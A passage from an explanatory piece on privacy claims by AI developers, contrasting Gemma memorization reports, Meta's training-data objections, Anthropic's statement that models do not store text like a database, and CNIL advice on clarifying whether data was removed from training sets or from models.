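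Google's reports on its Gemma models are more informative than a statement about refusals because they include memorization rates that outsiders can compare between models. These rates mostly cover randomly chosen passages, however. Meta lets people object to the use of their data for training but, as the HmbBfDI warned users, an objection affects only future training, so a late objection gives no assurance about existing models.

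Anthropic has told users that its models don't store text like a database. This is true of every language model but has little bearing on privacy, since a model can output a phone number without having a database entry for it. A reader may still take the statement to mean the fourth claim.

"We removed the data" is the most ambiguous of the four, because a developer can delete a web page from its training collection within hours and leave the current model unchanged. The CNIL recommends that developers tell people whether they understood a request as concerning the training data or the model, and what they did about it. If a developer has found no sign that the model memorized someone's data but can't rule it out, the CNIL recommends telling the person so.
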